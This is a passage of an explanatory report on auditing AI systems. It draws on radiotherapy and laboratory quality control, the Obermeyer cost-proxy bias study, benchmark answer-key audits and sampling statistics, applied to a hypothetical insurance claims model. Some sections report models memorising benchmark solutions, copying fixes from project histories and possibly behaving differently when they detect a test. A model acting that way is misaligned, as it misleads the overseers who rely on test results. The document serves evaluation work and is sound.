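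The auditors had planned to test each centre on both ways of setting up a treatment, isocentric and at a fixed distance from the skin. They were short of money and time, so they let each centre choose the one it used most. Clark and colleagues write that the full test might have revealed a serious planning error years before anyone identified it. They do not name the hospital, but the description fits North Staffordshire. Only 6% of patients there had isocentric treatment, so the hospital would have passed a test of the setup it used most.

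Later audits found less variation between centres. The standard deviation of the difference between measured and stated dose fell from 1.5% in the first audit to 1.0% in the mid-1990s and 0.7% in audits since 2003. Clark and colleagues attribute this to better measurement protocols and quality management as well as to the audits, but the figures do not show how much each contributed.

Hospitals that give complex treatments often measure each patient's plan on their own phantom before treatment, which is a form of case review. *Evaluation of the efficiency and effectiveness of independent dose calculation* describes a clinic that made about 4,000 such checks in three years and found no error that called for a new plan. Phantoms sent by an outside body revealed more problems. *Quality Assurance for Clinical Trials* reports that 763 institutions received a head-and-neck phantom to treat between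 2001 and 2011, and that 18% of 1,139 attempts fell outside tolerances of 7% in dose or 4 mm in position. *Survey results of 3D‐CRT and IMRT quality assurance practice* reports that calculation errors affected 68% of failing phantoms and 17% of passing ones.

The clinic may have been better than most. However, *Cross verification of independent dose recalculation* cites studies in which measurements of individual plans missed some errors in dose calculation and plan transfer. Case review was still useful at the clinic, because staff who read patients' charts at the start of treatment and every week found data-entry errors that the measurements had missed.

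An organisation that copies audit by peers would probably inherit some of its weaknesses. Misson and colleagues report that volunteers run the regional network, that regions developed different methods and so cannot compare their results directly, and that nobody has funded follow-up after the first audits of some complex techniques. Audits can also contain errors of their own. Clark and colleagues report that in a postal audit of 57 centres, deviations of 77%, 29% and 14% came from mistakes in carrying out the test and had no effect on patients. The auditors' instruments also all trace back to one national standard, so every audit could miss an error in that standard.

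### Control samples and control charts

Clinical laboratories produce results all day, so they test themselves much more often. At set intervals, a laboratory analyses a control sample, a manufactured material with a known target value, and plots the result on a control chart. The chart has lines at the target and at fixed numbers of standard deviations above and below it.

*Internal quality control*, a history of the method, explains that laboratories in the 1950s treated any control result more than two standard deviations from the mean as a warning. Even when nothing is wrong, about 5% of results fall outside that range. A laboratory with 40 independent control results a day would have at least one false alarm on more than four days in five. In the 1980s James Westgard proposed combinations of rules that would raise fewer false alarms and still detect most errors.

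One Westgard rule rejects a single result more than three standard deviations from the mean. Another rejects four results in a row that are all more than one standard deviation from the mean on the same side. If the analyser shifts by one standard deviation, the single-result rule takes about 44 results on average to raise an alarm, and the four-in-a-row rule takes about 30. When nothing is wrong, the four-in-a-row rule raises a false alarm about once in 940 results, compared with once in 370 for the single-result rule. It does better on both counts because a systematic error keeps pushing results in the same direction. The single-result rule is better suited to catching a sudden large error in one result, and laboratories use both.

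*Recommendations for the application and follow-up of quality controls in medical laboratories* recommends that a set of control rules have a probability above 90% of detecting an error and below 5% of rejecting good results. It also recommends that the laboratory stop releasing results once it has confirmed an error, and estimate how far the error distorted results it has already released. A control chart makes this look-back easier because it shows roughly when the error began.

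A fault can go undetected if it starts and ends between two control samples, as when a clot briefly blocks a pipette. Control samples are also manufactured and may behave differently from patients' blood, so the analyser may measure one correctly and the other incorrectly. *Moving average procedures as an additional tool for real-time analytical quality control* recommends that laboratories also monitor patients' results, for example by tracking the mean of the most recent ones (a moving average).

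### Why an average reveals a shift that single results hide

Suppose an analyser's results all shift upwards by half a standard deviation. If the results follow a normal distribution, the share that lies more than two standard deviations from the old mean rises from about 4.6% to 7.3%. Among 100 results, that means about seven outliers instead of four or five. Chance makes this count vary by about two from one batch of 100 to the next, so the increase is only weak evidence of a shift.

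The mean of the same 100 results is much more sensitive. Its standard error is one tenth of a standard deviation, so the shift moves the mean by five standard errors, which almost never happens by chance. The shortfall on the insurer's old houses is similar in size to this shift, at a little under half a standard deviation.

The calculation needs a stable mix of patients, and it must use the standard deviation of patients' results, which includes real differences between people. Zhang, Wang and colleagues note in *Practical application of the patient data-based quality control method* (2024) that the method detects errors better when biological variation is small. If the standard deviation of patients' results is four times that of repeated measurements of one control sample, a shift of half the control sample's standard deviation moves the mean of 100 patients by only 1.25 standard errors.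 The laboratory would need 1,600 patients for the same shift to move the mean by five standard errors.

Patients' results can reveal an error that control samples miss. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Application and insights on patient-based real-time quality control*, describe how Peking Union Medical College Hospital monitored the daily share of patients who tested positive for a thyroid antibody. The rate exposed a faulty batch of reagent that the laboratory's internal controls had not detected. He, Gu and colleagues (2022) offer a useful measure of such a system in *A study of the moving rate of positive results*. They inserted artificial biases into a year of real results and calculated the median number of patient samples affected before the method raised an alarm. The equivalent measure for an insurer would be the number of wrong payments made before anyone noticed.

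Laboratories also take part in external quality assessment, in which an outside organiser sends the same samples to many laboratories and compares their answers. This can show that one laboratory differs from the rest, but laboratories that use the same method may all be wrong in the same way. *Missed detection of significant positive and negative shifts in gentamicin assay*, a paper on a blood test for an antibiotic, warns that when the results of a whole group of laboratories shift, staff often blame the artificial sample material, though the cause may be a changed reagent or calibration value. A laboratory that makes this mistake may adjust its control chart to fit the new results, which makes the error look normal.

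### Reference cases for an AI system

An organisation can test an AI system in the same way, using reference cases. Detecting each of the three faults in the hypothetical claims system requires a different kind of reference case.

| Fault | Reference cases that would reveal it | Source of the correct answer | A test that would miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 65 instead of 55 | Storm claims with wind speeds of 54, 55, 60, 64 and 65 | The insurance policy | Claims with wind speeds of 40 and 80 only |
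| Hotel nights return zero | Claims with known hotel stays, read through the live booking feed at many different times | The hotel bills | Claims in which the tester types in the number of nights |
| Low estimates for old houses | 100 old houses that builders have since repaired | The builders' final invoices | 100 houses of which only ten are old |

One well-chosen test case is enough to reveal the error in the wind-speed threshold, because the rule gives the same wrong answer every time. Detecting the error for old houses takes many old houses, to average out the scatter. If only ten houses in a hundred are old, the shortfall lowers the overall average by £40, which is well within its standard error of about £90.

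The insurer should run the whole set before release, as a hospital should when it commissions planning software, and again after any change to the model, the prompt, the rules, the data feeds or the handlers' instructions. The instructions are included because the software at North Staffordshire calculated correctly, and only a test of the dose that reached the patient would have exposed the second correction. The insurer should therefore follow each reference claim through to the payment that a household would receive, including any change the handler makes to the figure.

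Scheduled tests are also necessary, because a supplier may update a model without telling its customers and a data feed may fail without anyone changing it. Misson and colleagues report that UK hospitals in radiotherapy trials need an external audit at least every three years, and sooner after a major change. An AI system that changes every few weeks needs a much shorter interval. Frequent testing matters even more for intermittent faults. If the booking records fail to load 2% of the time at random, testing one claim a week would take almost a year on average to encounter the fault.

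Running the same cases every time makes a change easier to detect, because the differences between houses cancel out. Suppose estimates vary by £900 between houses but by only £150 when the model prices the same house twice. If an update lowers every estimate by £100, two runs of the same 100 houses will differ by nearly five standard errors. If the second run used 100 different houses, the difference would be less than one standard error. This comparison can't detect a shortfall that was already there at the first run.

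### What a passed test leaves open

The dose from a radiotherapy beam depends on a limited number of physical quantities and usually changes smoothly as they change, so physicists can learn a good deal about the doses between measured points from a few measurements. Photographs and free text don't vary in such an orderly way, so a model may price two old houses correctly and misprice a third that looks much like them.

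Even in radiotherapy, equipment that tests well under standard conditions can do worse under others. Clark and colleagues report that in a UK audit of electron beams, every measurement under standard conditions was within 2.5% of the expected dose. For a small field of a non-standard shape, only 90% of measurements were within 5%, and the auditors asked three departments to investigate differences of more than 10%.

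No set of reference cases can cover every input to an AI system. The insurer can improve its chances of catching faults by drawing cases from real claims, choosing extra ones from unusual subgroups and from either side of each threshold, and adding new ones whenever it discovers a fault. A pass is then good evidence that the system handles the kinds of claim in the set correctly, but weak evidence about other kinds.

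An AI model can memorise reference cases if they and their answers end up in its training data, a problem laboratories do not have because an analyser cannot memorise a control sample. Developers can cause a similar problem without any training by adjusting a prompt until it passes a set they have seen many times. People can also practise for a test, as some institutions did when they irradiated the head-and-neck phantom repeatedly because they wanted better results. Any improvement may have carried over to patients' treatment or been limited to the phantom.

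The best protection is to keep the test cases away from the people and companies that build the system, and to replace some of the cases regularly. Recently settled claims are a good source, because a model cannot have trained on an invoice that did not exist when its training ended. The insurer can also compare the model's scores on old and new cases. If the two sets are equally difficult and the model does much better on the old cases, it has probably learned their answers.

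A model may also treat test cases differently from real ones. Invented claims tend to have sharp photographs, complete forms and round numbers, which may make them easier for a model to handle, much as manufactured control material can behave differently from blood. A capable language model may also detect that it is being tested and respond more carefully than usual. Either effect would make the score too high. The insurer can reduce the risk by using real claims with their blurred photographs and missing fields, sending them through the normal channel among live work, and stopping the payment only after the system has produced its answer. These steps can't eliminate the risk, because a model might respond to a clue that the testers haven't noticed.

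Monitoring live outputs avoids both problems, since it uses no test material to memorise or recognise. *Comparison of EWMA, MA, and MQ Under a Unified PBRTQC Framework* (2026) argues that laboratories should monitor patients' results continuously, but acknowledges that a varied patient population makes small shifts harder to detect. Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Tier Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control Program*, addressed this using 384,730 creatinine results from three measuring systems. They grouped hospital departments with similar results and monitored the ratios between instruments as well as the averages. When two instruments test similar patients, a change in the ratio suggests a fault in one of them, because a change in the patients would affect both and leave the ratio about the same.

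An insurer could do something similar by randomly assigning claims to two differently built models and tracking the ratio of their average estimates. A bad update to one model would move the ratio, even during a storm that changed the mix of claims, but a shortfall that both models had from the start would not.

The insurer should also decide in advance what happens when the system fails a reference case. Somebody should check the case, because it may be wrong, as it was in the postal audit. But it is easy to conclude too quickly that the expected answer is out of date and replace it with the system's new one. That can hide a real change in the system, just as a laboratory can hide a real shift by adjusting its chart. Anyone who changes an expected answer should have to justify the change from the policy, the bill or the invoice, and never from the output under test.

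## Auditing the rules, the data definitions and the answer keys

A rule audit checks the standards that outputs are judged against. If the insurer's testers had copied the 65 miles per hour figure from the system's settings instead of reading the policy, every storm claim among their reference cases would have passed.

### How to carry out a rule audit

An audit can proceed in five steps, and few people have the skills for all of them.

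| Step | Faults it can expose | Expertise it needs |
|---|---|---|
| List every rule that shapes an output | Rules nobody is responsible for, conflicting versions of one rule, settings left over from testing | Staff who run the system, with the supplier's help |
| Trace each rule to the purpose or law it should serve | A threshold that contradicts the policy, a target that differs from the goal | A lawyer or policy specialist, and someone who knows the work |
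| Recompute a few outputs from raw inputs | Fields that load wrongly, wrong units, a correction applied twice | An analyst with access to the original documents |
| Test boundary cases | A threshold in the wrong place, "more than" instead of "at least", mishandled blanks | A software tester who can submit trial cases |
| Change one attribute at a time and compare the outputs | Reliance on a feature that should not matter, or indifference to one that should | A tester, a statistician if outputs vary between runs, and someone who can judge which differences are justified |

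The list for the claims system would start with the repair model's target variable, the quantity the model learned to predict. That could be what builders charged for past repairs or what the insurer paid for them, and the two differ if the insurer used to underpay. The list would also include the definition of each data field, every threshold, the scoring guide for grading the system's answers, and the prompt if a language model reads the claim form. A field's definition should state what the system stores when the booking records fail to load.

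An auditor can't compile a complete list from documents alone. The technologists at North Staffordshire followed an unwritten procedure, so an auditor would have had to watch them work or ask them to explain a calculation. An organisation may not know which systems it has. Medical Device Network, a trade news site, reports that a University of Chicago guide for healthcare organisations includes steps to list their algorithms, then screen them for bias and adjust or scrap the biased ones.

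To trace a rule, the auditor writes down the clause, law or purpose meant to justify it and compares the rule with it. The threshold of 65 fails immediately because the policy sets it at 55. Legal knowledge matters most where a rule affects what people are owed, as with income averaging in Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare overpayments. Where no text settles the question, the auditor needs a statement of what the system is for. Chicago Booth's *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021) advises stating the ideal target before working with the data, because it is otherwise tempting to settle for whatever the database contains.

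Recomputation should start from documents that the system did not produce, such as the hotel's bill. The auditor applies the written definitions by hand and compares each intermediate and final figure with the system's. Nobody can recompute a large trained model's estimate this way, but an auditor can still check the model's inputs and the arithmetic that turned its estimate into a payment. A wrong formula shows up in the first claim recomputed, but a small sample of claims can miss an intermittent fault. Agreement shows only that the system follows its definitions, which may be wrong.

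Boundary tests can locate a threshold even when the auditor can't read the settings. Suppose the system refuses a test claim with a wind speed of 40 and pays the same claim at 80. The auditor halves the gap each time, trying 60 (refused), 70 (paid), 65 (paid), 62 (refused), 63 (refused) and 64 (refused). These eight claims place the threshold between 64 and 65, provided there is only one. Other boundaries worth testing include the first and last day of a policy, the maximum payment, and the difference between a zero that means "none" and a blank that means "unknown".

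The last step, a paired test, compares two cases that differ in a single attribute. The auditor could submit the same photographs twice, once with 1890 as the year of construction and once with 1990. If the estimate is lower for the older date, the date caused the difference, because nothing else changed. If the model's answers to the same input vary, the auditor needs many pairs, or several runs of each, before a small difference means much.

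A paired test does not show which of the two estimates is correct or whether the difference is justified. Some pairs include cases that are impossible in practice, such as lime plaster from 1890 in a house built in 1990, and a model's response to these may reveal little about how it handles real claims. The test can also give false reassurance when the attribute that matters is not among the model's inputs, as a well-known case from American healthcare illustrates.

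### A health programme that selected patients by cost

Many American hospitals run care management programmes, which give patients with complex health needs extra nursing attention and appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial algorithms to choose among patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one such algorithm at a large academic hospital, using records from 2013 to 2015 on 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients.

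The hospital's system automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether the programme would benefit them. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

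Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection to estimate how many places this affected. They replaced the healthiest white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of automatically identified patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The cause was the target variable. The algorithm used insurance claims from one year to predict a patient's total medical costs in the next, and the hospital treated the prediction as a measure of need. An article from Brookings calls the cost prediction the "actual target" and the intended goal of finding people who are about to get sick the "ideal target". The two differed because Black patients had medical costs about $1,801 lower per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest poorer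 access to care, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients as possible reasons.

The algorithm predicted costs well. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. An analyst who compared predicted with actual costs for each group would have found almost no bias, and the algorithm would have passed a test against reference cases if the expected answers were costs.

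Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way, each on a different target, to see how much the choice of target mattered. They then looked at the 3% of patients each model rated as highest-risk.

| Target the model learned to predict | Share of all costs in the highest-risk group | Share of all active chronic conditions in that group | Black patients in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
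| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three targets are defensible, and the models differed only modestly in how much cost or illness they captured. But the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first model to the last. A developer who chose among the models by overall accuracy would have had little indication of this difference.

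Case review did little to correct the error. Doctors saw information from patients' records before deciding whom to enrol, and 19.2% of the patients enrolled were Black. That was not statistically different from the 18.3% that random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each score band would have produced 26.9%. Administrative rules also affected enrolment, so these figures do not measure the doctors' judgement alone. A doctor could see that a patient was ill, but not that white patients with the same score tended to be healthier.

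A paired test on race would have found no difference, because the algorithm did not use race as an input. The auditor could truthfully have reported that race had no effect on the score, and the hospital might have taken this as proof of fairness. A more useful test would have paired patients with identical diagnoses but different past spending. The inputs included detailed costs, so the patient with lower spending would probably have scored lower. However, an auditor would have tried this pair only after suspecting that spending was a poor measure of need.

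An auditor can check the target against its purpose without any such suspicion. An auditor who wrote "total medical costs next year" beside "patients with complex health needs" would have had to ask whether the two were the same. Asking would not have proved harm, because sicker patients do cost more on average, so cost might have been a harmless substitute. Proving harm required diagnoses, laboratory results and insurance claims for nearly 50,000 patients, which few auditors have.

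The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients and confirmed the result. In its data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then replaced future cost with an index that combined predictions of health and cost, keeping the same inputs and training process. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. They tested the retrained model on existing data, so the reduction does not show how many more Black patients later received care.

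New York's regulators responded within days of publication. They told UnitedHealth Group to show that its product, Impact Pro, was not discriminatory or to stop using it, according to Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. In their letter, they objected to using historic spending to triage current patients, according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. The company defended its product, according to Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019).

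### Answer keys that people had already checked

An auditor also has to examine the standard for judging whether an output is correct. AI benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with answer keys that developers use to compare models, offer unusually good evidence about such standards because people have checked some of them item by item, more than once. A wrong answer key is a systematic error in the measurement because it marks the same correct solution wrong every time, whichever model produces it.

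SWE-bench tests whether a model can repair real software. Each task comes from a resolved problem report in one of 12 open-source projects. The model is given the report and the code, and its repair counts as correct only if it passes a set of hidden automated tests. Many of these tests came from the developers who fixed the original problem, and some accept only that particular fix. In one task, the report described a setting that the software ignored, but the hidden test required a warning in exact words that the developers had agreed on in a later discussion.

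OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the company tried to remove such tasks. It hired 93 software developers who knew the programming language and had passed a qualifying test. For each of 1,699 tasks, three developers separately rated two kinds of fault from 0 to 3: vague problem descriptions and tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any of the three gave either fault a 2 or 3.

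The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI chose 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified. The best score of OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the screening removed faulty tasks and not just hard ones.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many faults still remained. It describes an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because the company's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they raised. The reviewers found material faults in at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details of one particular solution, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description never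 mentioned. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that appeared nowhere in the task, so many valid solutions failed. Another task described one bug, but its tests covered three.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI selected because a strong model often failed them, and faulty tests are one cause of failure. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500 in the benchmark. If the engineers were right about those, 16% is a lower bound, because the other 362 tasks were not audited. Some of those could have tests that are too lenient, which let models pass and so keep tasks out of a sample chosen for failures.

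A model that solved every sound task and none of the 82 flawed ones would score about 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so the answer key may explain much of the remaining gap to 100%. A faulty key can also favour models that memorised the solutions during training, because they can pass even unfair tests. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's reasoning referred to the software release that had introduced the unstated requirement.

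The 2026 audit was also an item-by-item check by people, so the history does not show that such checking is useless. The audit had the advantages of using twice as many reviewers per task as the 2024 screening and concentrating on tasks that a capable model kept failing. A developer who reads a test in isolation has to imagine every valid solution it might reject, whereas repeated failures by a good model help identify the tests most worth examining. The two reviews may also have applied different standards, because the 2024 screening kept tasks whose faults its reviewers considered minor.

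OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor and then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks further, and a researcher made the final judgement, classing 200 as broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286, forming their own view before reading the automated analysis, and classed 249 as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of all the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

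The engineers reviewed only tasks that the filter had flagged, so 249 may be too low for the whole set. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports one person's audit of every task. The post puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%, which is a narrower category than broken tasks. It also says the benchmark's maintainers did not reply to a report of the problem.

Some of the broken tasks have the opposite fault: their tests accept incomplete repairs. The engineers named this as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. The best models had passed 80.3% of the tasks. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, those models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Lenient tests could explain some of those passes, and copying could explain others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI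 coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

Expert reviewers also missed errors in FrontierMath, a benchmark of original mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, most of which take a researcher hours to solve, and some days. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch AI released a new version in June. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12, so the changes affected 42% of the original 350, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

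Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical". All the models scored higher on the corrected version, but their ranking stayed similar. A faulty answer key may therefore do little harm to someone comparing two models, but may mislead someone who requires a minimum score before using a model.

Both organisations had an interest in what they were auditing. OpenAI's models take the coding tests, so the company benefits if the benchmark is blamed for their failures, and OpenAI also funded FrontierMath. However, OpenAI's audits exposed memorisation by its own model and a mistake in its own advice. The errors they reported are specific enough for others to check where the tasks are public.

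An insurer can apply the same method to its scoring guide, starting with the reference claims that a capable model or a good claims handler repeatedly fails. It should also check a few claims everybody passes, because a lenient guide produces no failures to investigate.

### Faults that a rule audit can miss

The claims system's repair model learned from its training photographs to underprice lime plaster. An auditor could verify every written rule without discovering this, because nothing in the system's settings calls for it. A language model may also use the age of a house despite a prompt instruction to ignore it, even if the auditor was right to approve the wording. Paired tests can reveal such behaviour, but only for attributes that the auditor thinks to change. If the repair model responds only to the photographs, an auditor who varies the year of construction but not the type of plaster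 may miss the underpricing.

Auditors may also accept the premise that caused the error. Before Obermeyer's study, the Society of Actuaries had evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind, including the one later found to be biased, by how accurately they predicted cost. The developers had used the same target, so even a flawless evaluation could have missed the bias, and a second firm of actuaries using that target would probably have missed it too.

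An auditor can reduce this risk by asking people outside the field, including some the system affects, what it should achieve, and then testing it with a measure its developers did not use. Obermeyer and colleagues compared scores with blood tests and diagnoses as well as bills. The insurer could similarly ask households whether the payment covered the repair. If owners of old houses report much larger shortfalls than owners of new ones, the insurer has grounds to question its definition of repair cost, even when every estimate matches the approved price list.

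## Choosing a sample and reading its result

A rule audit can miss what a model has learned, so the insurer also has to examine outputs. Reviewers do not have time to examine every claim carefully, but they can examine a sample. What they find depends on the sample's size, how the insurer chose it and what they can recognise.

### The chance that a sample reveals a fault

Suppose a fault affects a proportion *p* of outputs and reviewers recognise it with sensitivity *s*. A reviewer who examines one output picked at random finds the fault with probability *ps*, because the output must be faulty and the reviewer must notice. The probability of finding nothing in that output is 1 − *ps*, and the probability of finding nothing in *n* such outputs is (1 − *ps*)ⁿ. The sample therefore reveals the fault at least once with probability

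1 − (1 − *ps*)ⁿ.

If the fault affects 1% of outputs and reviewers never miss it, the chance of finding it at least once in a sample of 300 outputs is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The table shows how quickly this chance falls as reviewers miss more of the faulty outputs.

| Reviewer sensitivity | Chance that 300 outputs reveal a fault in 1% of outputs | Outputs needed for a 95% chance | Highest fault rate still plausible after 300 outputs with no finding |
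|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 299 | 1.0% |
| 70% | 88% | 427 | 1.4% |
| 10% | 26% | 2,995 | 10% |
| 0% | 0% | No number is enough | 100% |

Sensitivity matters as much as sample size. If showing reviewers the hotel bill raises their sensitivity from 10% to 100%, it helps as much as making the sample ten times as large. The insurer can estimate sensitivity by planting known faults among the outputs.

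The last row applies to the old houses whenever nothing in the file suggests a higher estimate.

The formula assumes that one miss does not make the next more likely, which is often untrue. Suppose half the handlers always recognise a certain fault and the other half never do, so that average sensitivity is 50%. If one handler examines all 300 outputs, the chance of finding a fault present in 1% of outputs is about 48%, because it depends mostly on which kind of handler was chosen. If handlers of both kinds share the outputs equally, the chance is about 78%. Dividing a sample among reviewers with different backgrounds is therefore better.

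The chance that a sample reveals a fault depends on how many outputs are reviewed and hardly at all on the percentage, yet many organisations set sample size as a percentage. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail*, an opinion article, imagines an insurer whose weekly decisions rise from 1,000 to 5,000 when it adopts AI, while the share that people review drops from 10% to perhaps 5%. The article treats the drop as a weaker control. But the number reviewed rises from 100 to 250, which, with perfect reviewers, raises the chance of finding a 1% fault from 63% to 92%. The article is right about protection for individual customers, since 95% of the faulty outputs would take effect unreviewed, and the sample helps those customers only if somebody acts on what it reveals.

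Samples also take time to build up. An insurer that handles 2,000 claims a week and samples 60 of them needs five weeks to reach 300. By then a new fault in 1% of claims would have affected 100 households.

### What a clean sample shows

When reviewers find no faults in a sample of *n* outputs, the fault rate is unlikely to be above 3/*n*. Statisticians often use this limit, which is known as the rule of three. For 300 clean outputs, the limit is 1%. It is approximately the fault rate *p* that would produce a clean sample only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

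This limit applies to faults that the reviewers would have recognised. With imperfect reviewers it becomes 3/(*ns*), the formula used for the last column of the table. A report of "no errors in 300 claims" therefore means little without information on what the reviewers could see and how often they notice such faults.

Even with perfect reviewers, an error rate of 1% may be too high to accept, since it would mean 1,000 wrong decisions in 100,000 claims. The rule means that a true rate of 1% or more would rarely produce a clean sample, not that the true rate is 95% certain to be below 1%. Someone who already had good reason to expect a fault should remain more doubtful after a clean sample than someone who had none.

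The limit is also an average over all the outputs in the sample, so it can be far too low for a small subgroup. If a subgroup makes up 2% of claims, a random sample of 300 contains about six of them. Finding no errors in those six is compatible with an error rate of up to 39% in that subgroup. (The rule of three gives 50%, but it is inaccurate at such small numbers.) And the sample describes only the period it came from, so a model update the following week may make it irrelevant.

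### Seeing an error and recognising a pattern

Suppose the system gets 40% of claims wrong in a subgroup that makes up 2% of all claims, and 3% wrong everywhere else. A random sample of 300 claims will contain, on average, about 2.4 wrong decisions from the subgroup and about nine from elsewhere. Reviewers who catch every error would see at least one of the subgroup's errors in 91% of such samples. But they need to see at least two to notice a repetition, and in 31% of samples they would see one or none.

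Two or three errors may not reveal it either. The reviewers see about 11 wrong claims, which differ in date, region, type of damage, age of house and much else. Any two are likely to have something in common by chance. Even a reviewer who suspects the right feature has only about six claims to test the idea on. If two of the six are wrong, the subgroup's true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 78%.

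If the insurer instead draws 50 claims at random from the subgroup, it can expect about 20 errors, compared with one or two if the subgroup had the same error rate as the other claims. The plausible range for the subgroup's error rate narrows to roughly 26% to 54%. A simple random sample of all claims would need 2,500 claims to include 50 from the subgroup.

Stratified sampling means drawing a separate random sample from each of several groups, called strata. Somebody must name the groups before the sample is drawn. Finding groups that nobody has named requires searching through many outputs.

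The insurer must also combine the strata correctly. If it samples 50 claims from the subgroup and 250 from the rest, it will find about 27 or 28 errors in 300, an apparent error rate of 9%. The true rate is 3.7%. To recover it, the insurer weights each stratum by its share of all claims:

0.02 × 40% + 0.98 × 3% = 3.7%.

The insurer can study a small subgroup closely without making the overall estimate much worse. If 50 of the 300 claims come from the subgroup, the standard error of the overall rate is about 1.1 percentage points, the same as in a simple random sample. If 150 came from the subgroup and 150 from the rest, the standard error would rise to 1.4 points.

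The loss can be much larger with more strata of very unequal size. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, simulated audits of AI answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions, with the answers divided into strata by the model's stated confidence. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, checking 200 answers divided equally among the strata gave an estimate of accuracy with a typical error of 4.56 percentage points. Dividing them in proportion to stratum size reduced the error to 2.46 points. An organisation should therefore decide whether it mainly wants the overall rate or a comparison between groups before it divides up its reviewers' time.

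### Four ways to choose outputs

| Selection | What the insurer would do | What it is good for | What can escape it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Give every claim the same chance of selection | Estimating the overall error rate | Patterns in small subgroups |
| Stratified | Draw a random sample from each of several groups, such as old and modern houses | Comparing groups | Errors in groups that nobody thought to define |
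| Risk-based | Choose claims where a mistake would do the most harm | Preventing serious losses | Small errors that add up, and harms the risk score leaves out |
| Uncertainty-based | Choose claims where the model reports low confidence | Correcting many errors per hour of review | Confident errors |

Insurance Thought Leadership reports that a model bulletin from the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, supports risk-based selection by asking insurers to match their controls to the potential harm to consumers. But harm is hard to measure. If an insurer ranks claims by proposed payment, its reviewers will never see a wrongly refused claim, because the proposed payment is zero.

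Selecting claims by uncertainty usually finds more errors per claim reviewed than selecting them at random. Choi and colleagues found that models were generally more accurate when they reported higher confidence, but the reported confidence was a poor estimate of their chance of being right. On a second test, which combined text and images, all eight models were overconfident on average. The gap between confidence and accuracy was 10 points for the best-calibrated model, Claude Sonnet 5, and almost 60 points for the worst.

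### Confident errors

Suppose the insurer's system marks 1,000 of 10,000 claims as doubtful, and handlers check all the marked claims and find 150 errors, a rate of 15%. If the error rate among the other 9,000 claims is 2.5%, those claims contain another 225 errors. The marked claims are six times as likely to contain an error, but handlers who check only those claims miss 60% of all errors.

The handlers can't work this out from their own results. If nobody has examined the other 9,000 claims, they could contain between 0 and 9,000 errors, so the overall error rate could be anywhere from 1.5% to 91.5%. Choi and colleagues derive limits of this kind and connect the problem to verification bias, a term from medical statistics for the distortion that arises when only some cases get a definitive check. Checking a random 300 of the unmarked claims would turn up seven or eight errors and greatly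 reduce the uncertainty.

A search for doubtful outputs is especially likely to miss systematic errors. A system with a wind speed threshold of 65 will not mark a claim with a wind speed of 60 as uncertain. A zero in the field for hotel nights looks like any other zero. A model trained on few old houses may assign high confidence to its outputs for them because it does not distinguish them from new ones.

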